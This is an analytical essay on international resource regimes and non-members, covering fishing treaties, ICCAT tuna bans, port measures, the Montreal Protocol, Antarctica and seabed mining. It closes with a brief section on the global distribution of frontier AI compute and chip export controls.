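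Countries that register foreign owners' vessels and hardly supervise them are called *flags of convenience*. Hakai Magazine describes how owners hide behind shell companies and re-register their vessels in other countries to escape punishment. The vessel Viarsa 1 had flown Belize's flag but was flying Uruguay's when the authorities caught it. A vessel may have very little connection to the country whose flag it flies. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* counted 1,433 port visits by Panamanian fishing vessels, of which only 3.1% were to ports in Panama.

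A flag state's treaty commitments are a poor guide to how it supervises its fleet. *Flags for Sale* tested 38 factors that might attract foreign vessels to a flag. Foreign vessels favoured the flags of countries that largely failed to cooperate in managing shared stocks, whether or not those countries had ratified the main agreements.

### Access only for those who follow the rules

The 1995 United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement covers stocks that straddle national waters and the high seas, and species such as tuna that migrate long distances. It came into force in December 2001. Under Article 8(4), only states that belong to the regional fisheries body, or agree to apply its rules, have access to the fish those rules cover.

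Under Article 17 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, states that neither join a regional fisheries organization nor agree to apply its rules still have a duty to cooperate in conserving the stock. They must not authorize their vessels to fish for it. Members must share information about outsiders' vessels and take lawful measures to deter those vessels from undermining the rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Fish Stocks Agreement binds third states without their consent. A state that has ratified the Agreement but not joined the regional body has agreed in advance to follow that body's rules or keep its vessels away. A state that has joined neither has not agreed to this, although the law of the sea may still oblige it to cooperate in general terms. Vessel owners looking for lax regulation therefore have good reason to register in states that have joined neither.

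In exchange for closing the fishery to non-members, members must keep the regional body open to new ones. Article 8(3) entitles states with a "real interest" in the fishery to join on terms that do not discriminate against them, but it doesn't promise them a worthwhile share. Under Article 11, members decide how much a newcomer may catch by considering factors that include the state of the stock, existing fishing and the needs of coastal communities. If scientists recommend a limit of 100,000 tonnes and the members already catch all of it, a newcomer can have 5,000 tonnes only if the members reduce their own catch by that amount. The upstream states on the Nile faced the same difficulty.

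### The Atlantic tuna bans

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) was acting against outsiders before the Fish Stocks Agreement took effect. Its members had accepted cuts in their catches of bluefin tuna, which was badly overfished. In 1995 ICCAT used catch records, sightings at sea and trade data to identify Belize, Honduras and Panama as states whose vessels were undermining the cuts. Bluefin imports had to carry a statistical document, so a state's exports could show up in importing countries' records even if that state reported nothing.

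ICCAT (1996) told its members to ban bluefin imports from Belize, which had not replied to its requests, and from Honduras, which had replied but done nothing. The ban took effect in August 1997. Panama had replied several times and adopted a resolution to control its vessels, but was still exporting large amounts to Japan. In a separate decision, ICCAT (1996) gave Panama until 1 January 1998 to bring its fishing into line with ICCAT's rules.

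Japan's part in the ban mattered most. According to NOAA (1997), the American government's ocean agency, Japan imported about 90% of the world's bluefin harvest, while the United States imported no Atlantic bluefin from the three countries. An American ban alone would therefore not have reduced their bluefin sales.

When it decided to lift the bans, ICCAT recorded the responses of Panama (ICCAT, 1999), Honduras (ICCAT, 2001) and Belize (ICCAT, 2002).

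| State | What it did | How the bans ended |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | Registered no new bluefin vessels in the area from November 1997, cut its register to 85 licensed fishing vessels and joined ICCAT in December 1998 | ICCAT voted to lift the ban in 1999 |
| Honduras | Sharply cut the number of tuna vessels on its register and joined ICCAT | ICCAT voted in 2001 to lift bans on bluefin and swordfish |
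| Belize | Struck off many of the offending vessels, revised its law and began licensing and monitoring its fleet | ICCAT voted in 2002 to end bans on bluefin, swordfish and bigeye tuna in January 2004, unless it found the reforms incomplete |

FAO reports that Honduras's register also required owners of international fishing vessels to swear that they would not fish for tuna. Panama, which had been talking to ICCAT from the start, changed fastest, while Belize, which had ignored ICCAT, took longest.

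DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, also found that in several fisheries, trying to persuade flag states to join the regional bodies had achieved little, while shutting their fish out of members' markets had much more effect. Some flag states joined, and others removed vessels from their registers or restrained them.

It is less clear how many fish the bans saved, because a vessel that loses its flag can register under another. In 1999 ICCAT still suspected some Panamanian vessels of undermining its rules. A year later it agreed to ban bigeye tuna from Cambodia and from St Vincent and the Grenadines, as well as from Belize and Honduras (NOAA 2000), which suggests that some owners had moved to other registers. Similarly, *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* reports that illegal fishing for toothfish in the Southern Ocean fell substantially between 1995 and 2009, but the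 operators kept changing flags and fishing grounds as enforcement improved.

### Inspections in port

A ban on a country's fish punishes vessels that fish legally as well as those that don't, whereas port inspections can single out the offenders. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, parties must send foreign fishing vessels to designated ports, inspect them and turn away those with illegal catches. The agreement had 84 parties in September 2025, counting the European Union as one.

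In *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues (2025) used satellite data to see how large vessels on the high seas responded to such measures. According to the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*, the share of these vessels' estimated catch landed in member states doubled between 2016 and 2021, and the distance to a port in a non-member state nearly doubled.

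The first figure could rise without any vessel changing its behaviour. If a vessel always lands its fish in the same port and the port's country joins in 2018, the vessel's catch moves into the members' total. The distance is more persuasive evidence, because a longer trip to a lax port takes more fuel and time.

The study also found a loophole in the inspections. The agreement's detailed rules apply to foreign vessels, while domestic vessels need only face measures that are equally effective. Domestic vessels' share of port visits rose from 45% in 2015 to 66% in 2021. Among vessels that had changed flag, visits to members' ports under a domestic flag rose by 30% after the agreement took effect. Owners who once avoided the rules by flying the flag of a state outside the agreement may now avoid them by flying the flag of the member whose port they use.

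Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026) gives a more general measure, an index in which researchers commissioned by Pew scored each port state's exposure to illegal catches from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high). The global average fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023, from 2.40 to 2.25. But the score depends partly on whether the state belongs to the agreement, so joining lowers it even if the state's inspectors do nothing. The index also measures risk, not the amount of illegal fish landed.

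The risk also fell for non-members, though it remained higher than for members. Pew Charitable Trusts' *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026) attributes this largely to regional fisheries bodies, 13 of which have adopted similar port rules. If that is right, the treaty's standards have spread to some states that never joined it, which is the opposite of leakage.

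Governments may hesitate to join because they fear losing harbour business. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger Port Controls Do Not Hurt Revenue, Study Shows* (2024) reports that stricter controls were not driving vessels away. This suggests that joining may not reduce harbour business, but it could also mean that owners with illegal fish aboard did not expect inspectors to find it.

### The Bering Sea and the central Arctic Ocean

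The Donut Hole is a patch of high seas in the Bering Sea surrounded by Russian and American waters. Foreign fleets fished there for pollock in the 1980s. According to NOAA Fisheries catch records, they took 181,200 tonnes in 1984 and 1,447,600 tonnes, or 42% of the estimated stock, in 1989. By 1992 they could find only 10,000 tonnes. The fleets stopped commercial fishing in 1993, and the governments concluded their treaty in June 1994.

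In the central Arctic Ocean, ten parties signed an agreement in 2018, before anyone had fished there commercially.

| | Central Bering Sea | Central Arctic Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| In force | December 1995 | June 2021 |
| Members | China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea, United States | Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, United States |
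| Main rule | No pollock fishing while the stock is below 1.67 million tonnes | No commercial fishing until at least 2037 |
| Commercial catch beforehand | 1.4 million tonnes a year at its peak | None |
| Result | Almost no catch, but no recovery by 2009 | No commercial catch |

The Bering Sea treaty has some well-designed rules. It could take effect only after four states had ratified it, including Russia and the United States, the two coastal states (Marine Mammal Commission, *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources*, 1994). No member can keep the fishery open by refusing to agree on a catch limit. If the members deadlock, one Russian and one American institution estimate the stock together, and the limit is taken from a table in the treaty. If they lack the data for that, they assume one surveyed area holds 60% of the fish. A threshold of 1.67 million tonnes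 for the whole stock therefore means about one million tonnes in the surveyed area.

Members must also try to stop their vessels from changing flag to escape the rules, and must act against outsiders whose fishing threatens the treaty's aims. Other states can join only if every member agrees to invite them, which makes the treaty more closed than the arrangement the Fish Stocks Agreement set out a year later.

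None of this brought the pollock back. The stock estimate for 2009 was about 183,000 tonnes, less than 5% of the 1988 figure. In the summer of 2006, three South Korean vessels did about a week of trial fishing and caught one fish. The members seem to have complied almost perfectly, but they had little to gain by cheating, and the fleets had already stopped fishing before the treaty existed. The treaty is valuable because it would keep the fleets out if the stock ever recovered.

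The Arctic agreement required little sacrifice from its members for the opposite reason. None of them had boats, jobs or loans that depended on fishing there. Unlike the Nile states, the Arctic negotiators acted before anyone had a share to defend, and they included distant fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea, whose fleets were the most likely to fish there.

The members have found it harder to agree on how fishing might start. They were supposed to adopt rules for small exploratory catches by June 2024, but missed the deadline and moved it to June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*. WWF reported that the open questions included whether all the members must approve a fishing plan and how to enforce the rules. In February 2026 a working group in Tokyo was still negotiating. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026)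 took part through the American, Canadian and Danish delegations, so Inuit could contribute to the talks but had no vote of their own.

The catch under the Arctic agreement is zero, but it was also zero before the agreement, so it is not yet evidence that the agreement works. The agreement will be tested if the ice retreats and scientists find enough fish to attract a fleet.

### The Montreal Protocol

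In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

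The negotiators included four provisions on participation, three in the original text and one added in 1990:

- **Entry threshold.** The treaty needed at least 11 ratifications by states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Unlike the six-state rule on the Nile, this could not be met without the main users.
- **Trade with outsiders.** Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Bans on exports to non-members and on imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed in stages.
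- **Grace period.** Under Article 5, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.
- **Money.** In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to come if China and India joined.

The trade ban dealt with leakage. When the protocol came into force in January 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for about 82% of world consumption. A factory that moved to a non-member would therefore lose access to that share of the market. As more states joined, the market outside the protocol shrank, and fewer countries were willing to supply CFCs to a state that still needed them.

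About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature in 1987. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. In September 2009 Timor-Leste became the last of the UN's members at the time to ratify it, and every state has now joined.

### Trade, money or cheap substitutes

The largest users had good reasons to act even without a threat. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term. It put the benefits, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. Large chemical companies could also expect to sell the substitutes. Unlike a state on the polluted lake, the United States stood to gain by acting alone, so its membership is weak evidence that either the trade ban or the fund worked.

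Developing countries, by contrast, had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. China and India declined to join in 1987, when the treaty already included both the trade ban and the grace period, and joined after rich countries had promised money. This suggests that the fund mattered, particularly as both governments had demanded help with the costs. But the trade ban had also taken effect by then, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

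South Korea is better evidence that the trade ban led states to join. Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's trade provisions in the 1990s, reports that South Korea first expanded its CFC production and then joined because it feared exclusion from export markets. Many smaller countries made no CFCs and used few, so membership cost them very little, and it brought some aid.

Substitutes probably mattered most, because when a chemical costs little to replace, even a mild trade penalty or a modest payment can outweigh the cost of joining. The trade ban removed the advantage of staying outside the agreement, and the fund made it reasonable to expect poor countries to join.

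### The illicit CFC-11

Universal membership ended free-riding by outsiders but did not prevent cheating by members. Apart from minor exempt uses, every country should have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain a sudden rise.

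Scientists first noticed that the gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to new emissions in the north. Air reaching Hawaii also carried CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then compared peaks in the gas at stations on Jeju island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of the wind. They traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

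China's government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, back to roughly their level before the rise. The other members imposed no penalty, although the fund had earlier agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production.

Exposure seems to have worked here because the Chinese government had not endorsed the cheating and could stop it without much loss. It would have been a weaker remedy against a government that had ordered the production itself. Detection was also slow, as the first report came about five years after the rise. Measurements from the two stations could account for only about half the increase, or somewhat more. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace a local source, so a factory there might have escaped notice.

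### Coercion and equal treatment

Honduras joined the tuna commission while the commission's members were refusing to buy Honduran fish. A poor country that depends on exports can hardly ignore a group that includes its main customers, so the decision to join is weak evidence that Honduras accepted the rules. The same members had set the catch limits, judged the offenders and chosen the punishment.

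The members can reply that they imposed no legal duty on anyone. A third state has no general right to sell its goods in another country, and members who refuse to buy are controlling their own imports. This reply answers the objection from treaty law but not the one from trade law, because most governments have promised not to ban one another's goods or discriminate between them. Article XX(g) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows exceptions to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The introductory condition of Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

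Two disputes show what the exception requires. The United States banned Canadian tuna in 1979 after Canada seized American fishing boats. A trade panel later rejected the conservation defence because the United States had not similarly restricted its own tuna catch or consumption. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had demanded that all of them adopt essentially its own programme. The Appellate Body upheld a revised version in 2001, after the United States had allowed more flexibility and tried to negotiate with the remaining countries.

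By these standards the tuna commission behaved fairly well. It warned the three states, reviewed their replies and gave Panama extra time for cooperating. It also punished its own members. According to NOAA (1996), the meeting that approved the bans required members to repay in full any catch above their quotas, and repeat offenders faced a deduction of at least 125% and, as a last resort, import bans. One member, Equatorial Guinea, later faced such bans. A later ICCAT recommendation describes trade restrictions as a last resort that members must apply fairly, openly and without discrimination.

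Both treaties also let a non-member escape the penalty by following the rules. The tuna commission promised to lift its bans once a state's fishing practices matched the rules, whether or not the state had joined. Under Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol, members could trade with a non-member that they found to be in full compliance. These exceptions make the measures easier to defend as protection for the resource, because a government that objects to the institution can stay out and still sell its goods.

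Applying the same rule to every state can still leave them with very different amounts. If fishing limits are based on past catches, a country with a long-established fleet keeps a large quota, while one that is just beginning to fish may get almost nothing. The ozone treaty's members dealt with this by giving developing countries more time and money. The Fish Stocks Agreement also provides for help to developing states, including with building up their own fisheries, but it lets the states already fishing decide how much a newcomer may catch.

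## Antarctica and the deep seabed

Nobody has yet mined Antarctica or the deep ocean floor commercially. Governments have argued more about who may make the rules for these areas, which are outside any state's recognized control, than about how to share the minerals. Twelve states wrote the rules for Antarctica in 1959 and kept the power to decide which other states could vote. More than 150 states negotiated the rules for the deep seabed, and a few rich ones then rejected them.

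### Two kinds of member

The twelve states that founded the Antarctic Treaty had all done research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Seven of them claimed territory, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The treaty covers everything south of 60° south. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and it lets the voting members inspect any station. The treaty leaves the existing claims as they stood. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim, and no state may make a new one.

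Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but joining doesn't bring a vote. Only the *consultative parties* take decisions, by consensus. The founders hold this status permanently. Under Article IX(2), a state that joins later holds it only while it shows its interest through substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. As Ferrada explains in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026), the state must also have joined the 1991 environmental protocol and be accepted by every existing consultative party. The treaty has 58 parties, of which 29 can vote.

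The research requirement is defensible, since a state that runs a station bears some of the costs and knows the place it is helping to govern. But many governments can't afford a station, and the founding states keep their votes even if they do no research.

Under Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, each party promises to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. This commits members to respond if, say, a non-member builds a military base, though it puts no duty on the non-member. Members can also respond to a capable outsider by admitting it. India sent its first expedition in 1981–82 as a non-member, joined the treaty in August 1983 and had a vote the next month.

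### Malaysia's challenge

India asked the UN General Assembly in 1956 and 1958 to discuss Antarctica, without success. Malaysia revived the idea in 1982 and won support for a UN study from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. In August 1983 Malaysia, together with Antigua and Barbuda, formally asked for a debate. Their *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item* (Jacobs and Omardin, 1983) called for a "truly universal framework" of cooperation through the UN.

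The UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983) records the arguments over the Antarctic Treaty. Malaysia's delegate praised the founders for setting aside their territorial claims, but objected that the treaty asked other states to accept rules they had no part in making. Most of those states could not afford the research that would earn them a vote. He added that the voting members, known as the consultative parties, withheld information even from the treaty's other members and were negotiating rules for mining behind closed doors. He proposed treating Antarctica as the *common heritage of mankind*, an area that no state may own and whose benefits all should share. Antigua's ambassador also demanded the expulsion of South Africa, a founding member then under apartheid.

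Australia replied for the consultative parties that the treaty was open to every country and had kept weapons and war out of Antarctica. It argued that expecting states to agree on anything better was unrealistic, and that trying to replace the treaty could start an arms race or bring new territorial claims. Chile stressed the sacrifices of those who had explored the continent, and pointed out that developing countries such as itself were among them.

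Australia's argument works well for the ban on weapons, which benefits outsiders and burdens them very little. It works less well for mining, because the consultative parties were deciding who could extract minerals and on what terms. They risked dividing a shared resource without the other states that had an interest in it, as Egypt and Sudan had done with the Nile. Even if they had managed the continent well until then, that gave them no obvious right to divide it.

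The dispute hardened over the following years, and by 1986 the General Assembly was adopting its resolutions on Antarctica by recorded vote. According to *Antarctica reviewed*, almost all of the 18 consultative parties and the 14 other treaty members announced that they would not take part. The members without a vote in treaty decisions therefore mostly sided with those that had one, although they had the most reason to resent the two tiers. Some may have hoped to earn a vote of their own.

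### From a mining treaty to a mining ban

In 1988 the consultative parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under environmental controls. It could not take effect unless the states that claim territory there ratified it, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against the convention, and an Argentine supply ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula that January.

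The environmental protocol of 1991 replaced the abandoned convention. Article 7 bans all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. The protocol came into force in January 1998 and has no expiry date. From 2048 any consultative party may call a conference to review how the protocol works, but the conditions for lifting the ban are strict.

Malaysia gradually stopped opposing the treaty. Mahathir Mohamad, who had begun the campaign as prime minister, recommended joining in 2004, a year after he retired. In December 2005 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on Antarctica without a vote and, for the first time since 1983, did not schedule another discussion. When Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, it accepted the position that its delegate had called "accession without representation", and it still has no vote.

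Open accession cannot be the whole explanation, because Malaysia could have joined on much the same terms in 1983. But admitting other states to the upper tier of voting members probably weakened its campaign. Thirteen states gained a vote between September 1983 and the end of 1990, including Brazil, China and India, which would have been the natural leaders of any rival arrangement. Only three have gained one since. Malaysia's pressure may have made the existing voting members more welcoming, though states also had their own reason to seek a vote while the mining rules were being negotiated.

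Malaysia had feared that other states would take Antarctica's minerals. The mining ban removed that concern, since no state could be denied a share if none could mine. South Africa's move to majority rule in 1994 removed another grievance. Fatigue must have played some part too, after two decades of resolutions that the states with stations in Antarctica could ignore. Fatigue helps to explain why Malaysia dropped its objection to the two tiers even though nobody had addressed it. The mining ban looks like the most important of these causes, since it dealt with the largest stake, but the record is not enough to separate their effects cleanly. Malaysia's accession is only weak evidence that it had come to think the arrangement fair.

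### Deadlock among the voting members

The consultative parties now find it hard to admit anyone. At their meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, they considered applications from Belarus, Canada and Türkiye and reached no consensus on any of them, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia questioned whether Canada does enough research, since Canada has no dedicated infrastructure in Antarctica. Other members questioned the reach of Belarus's research, but Ferrada also points to the war in Ukraine, since Ukraine has a vote and is unlikely to support an ally of Russia. Opposition to either Canada's or Belarus's application made opposition to the other more likely.

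More voters also mean more possible objections, as in the larger laboratory groups. If each voting member had an independent 2% chance of objecting to an applicant, the applicant would succeed 75% of the time with 14 voters and 56% of the time with 29. By admitting newcomers, the insiders have therefore made it harder to admit more.

A separate commission, set up under a 1980 convention, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. It has 27 members and also decides by consensus. In 2009 it committed itself to a network of marine reserves, but it has created only two, the last in 2016, as a coalition of conservation groups complains in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*. In October 2026 China and Russia again blocked a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres that Argentina and Chile had proposed near the Antarctic Peninsula. UA.News' *CCAMLR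 fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that China proposed its own reserve, and a new definition of reserves that would limit their size and duration and allow fishing in them.

At the same meeting, Norway tried and failed to raise the catch limit for krill, the small crustacean that whales and penguins eat. The limit is 620,000 tonnes a year, and the fleets reached it early in both 2025 and 2026. The consensus rule makes an existing restraint as hard to remove as a new one is to add, so members frustrated over the reserves also benefit from the rule when it protects the krill limit.

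Complaints about secrecy have also continued since Malaysia's campaign ended. The rules of the consultative meetings require a public opening session, but Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) reports that the public sees at most the first 20 or 30 minutes of ceremonial speeches, while the session lasts two or three hours. Transparency has improved somewhat. Walters reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026) that the 2026 minutes came out in record time after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

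### The seabed as common heritage

Malaysia wanted to treat Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, an idea that came from debates over the deep seabed. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed it at the UN in 1967, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that it applied to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Governments were interested in the seabed's *polymetallic nodules*, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Many of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

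The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) turned this declaration into rules. No state may claim any part of the deep seabed, and the minerals belong to mankind as a whole. Every party to the convention belongs to the International Seabed Authority, which acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants to explore or mine needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state.

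The convention also set aside sites for countries that could not yet mine. An applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chose one part to reserve for developing countries or its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant received the other. Since the applicant did not know which part it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse. The Authority also obtained a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

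In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention, four voted against it and 17 abstained. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the mining rules, and Britain and West Germany abstained.

### A club of mining states

These governments had already prepared an alternative. The United States passed a law in 1980 that let it license its own companies to mine the deep seabed, and several other industrial states passed similar laws. In September 1982 Britain, France, West Germany and the United States agreed on how to deal with overlapping claims. In 1984 these four states and Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands promised not to license a site that another of them had already licensed.

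This partial agreement could keep its members' companies from fighting over the same nodules, but it gave them no rights that non-members had to respect. In 1985 the commission preparing the Authority's work declared such claims outside the convention "wholly illegal". France and Japan also registered sites with that commission, so that they could pursue claims under either the agreement or the convention.

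None of the eight ever mined the seabed. Metal prices were low, and a bank would hesitate to finance a mine when most of the world rejected the owner's title to it. The convention was weak too, because nearly all the states that had ratified it by 1994, when it was about to enter into force, were developing countries that could neither mine the seabed themselves nor easily pay for the Authority.

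Governments therefore adopted an agreement in July 1994 that rewrote the mining rules.

| | Convention of 1982 | After the agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members lend or guarantee the money for its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies could have to sell theirs to the Enterprise and developing countries | No compulsory transfer |
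| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling |
| Fixed fee | $1 million a year for each contract | Abolished |
| Later changes to the system | Three-quarters of the members could impose them on all | That procedure no longer applies |
| Votes in the Authority's 36-member Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds, but a majority of any one interest group can block a decision |

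The last change gave industrial states considerable protection. For example, four of the largest consumers of the metals form one interest group, so three of them can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The agreement also reserved a seat in that group for the state with the largest economy, meaning the United States, if it joined.

Seven of the eight states joined the convention between 1994 and 1998. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved the convention.

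The eight states won most of what they had asked for. Their threat to stay away was stronger than their threat to mine alone, because the Authority needed their money and their companies. The threat to mine alone probably did not win the concessions, since none of them was about to start mining. The concessions had also become easier to make by 1994, because many developing countries had turned towards free markets and few governments still expected seabed mining to make anyone rich soon.

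### The American route since 2025

The United States has since revived the alternative on its own. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which applies the 1980 law, changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

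Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that at least seven companies have submitted about a dozen applications since the order, and that nine seem to be active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies have requested or received under American law are about half the size of those the international community has designated for mining. Some overlap with sites that the Authority has already contracted to others, and some with areas it reserves for developing countries. If companies mined those reserves under American licences, they would take the share that the convention set aside for states without the technology.

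The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, is furthest ahead. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company applied the day after the new rule came out and now wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres. Part of this area overlaps sites that its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold under contracts with the Authority. The company is using both systems at once, much as France and Japan did in the 1980s.

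No company had permission to mine by late November 2026. NOAA had certified one of the company's applications, for exploration only, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) argues that the agency withheld documents from the public. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger application, which includes mining. Certification means a company has shown that it has the money, skill and plans to proceed. PJ Media supports the project, but its *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes that an environmental review and more public comments would follow certification. The company hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027.

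### Whether the common-heritage rule binds the United States

The American government treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that any state may do it with reasonable regard for the interests of others. The United States never ratified the convention, so the treaty rules on the Authority do not bind it. Opponents of the American position therefore have to show that the common-heritage principle has become customary law. The fact that the convention has 172 parties is strong evidence for this, and the United States itself voted for the 1970 declaration. The American government can answer that the 1980 law recorded this vote as support for a principle that a later treaty would define, and that it has rejected the treaty's definition ever since. The legal result is uncertain because a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming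 is sometimes exempt from it.

The obligations of the convention's members are clearer. Article 137 bars them from recognizing rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the convention. The Metals Company may have its nodules processed abroad, and if the plants are in member states, those governments could refuse the cargo, as importers did with tuna. Processing the nodules in the United States would avoid this problem.

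The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute the legality of the American route. At the Authority's assembly in July 2025, Palau's president said the company's promises to small island states had "proven false", according to e-mc2.gr's *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*. Forty-six countries want to slow or halt seabed mining, whoever authorizes it. But the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, 32 years after it was founded, so the company can say that the universal system offers no way to start mining. The countries that want a halt have little reason to finish the rules quickly.

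### Why the outcomes differed

The Antarctic Treaty's voting members decided which other states could vote. They could admit the most capable outsiders one at a time, giving each a stake in the arrangement. On the seabed, states outside the group that wanted to mine had already written the rules and outnumbered its members. That group prevailed because a universal authority could do very little without money or miners. In both cases, capability gave states more influence over decisions. States earned an Antarctic vote by running research programmes, and large consumers and investors gained the power to block decisions in the Seabed Authority's Council.

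The Antarctic mining ban treats states without stations or mining ships the same as all other states. The seabed rules promise states without them reserved sites and a share of the proceeds, but these benefits are worth something only if companies mine under contracts with the International Seabed Authority.

In 1994, supporters of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave up the deep-seabed mining rules that the United States disliked, before it was bound to join. They lost their leverage as a result, and all they can still offer the United States is its vacant seat at the International Seabed Authority.

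## Current agreements on advanced AI and who is outside them

The International Seabed Authority could do little without the few states that had money and mining companies. An agreement on the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier AI*, would likewise depend on the few states with *compute*, the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving 10% for all other countries combined.

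These shares are rough and dated because the dataset ended in March 2025 and covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. Chinese projects are also harder to count because their owners disclose less. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power, so governments control most of it only indirectly, by regulating companies.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who makes them

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre. A Singaporean firm owns the building and the chips, which an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. This compute would be counted as Malaysia's if the count is by location and as Singapore's if it is by ownership. Neither method would count any of it as China's, although a Chinese company is using it.

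Several governments could interfere here. Malaysia could inspect the data centre or cut off its power, Singapore could regulate the owner, and the United States could stop the chips from arriving. On 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its control over chip exports. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

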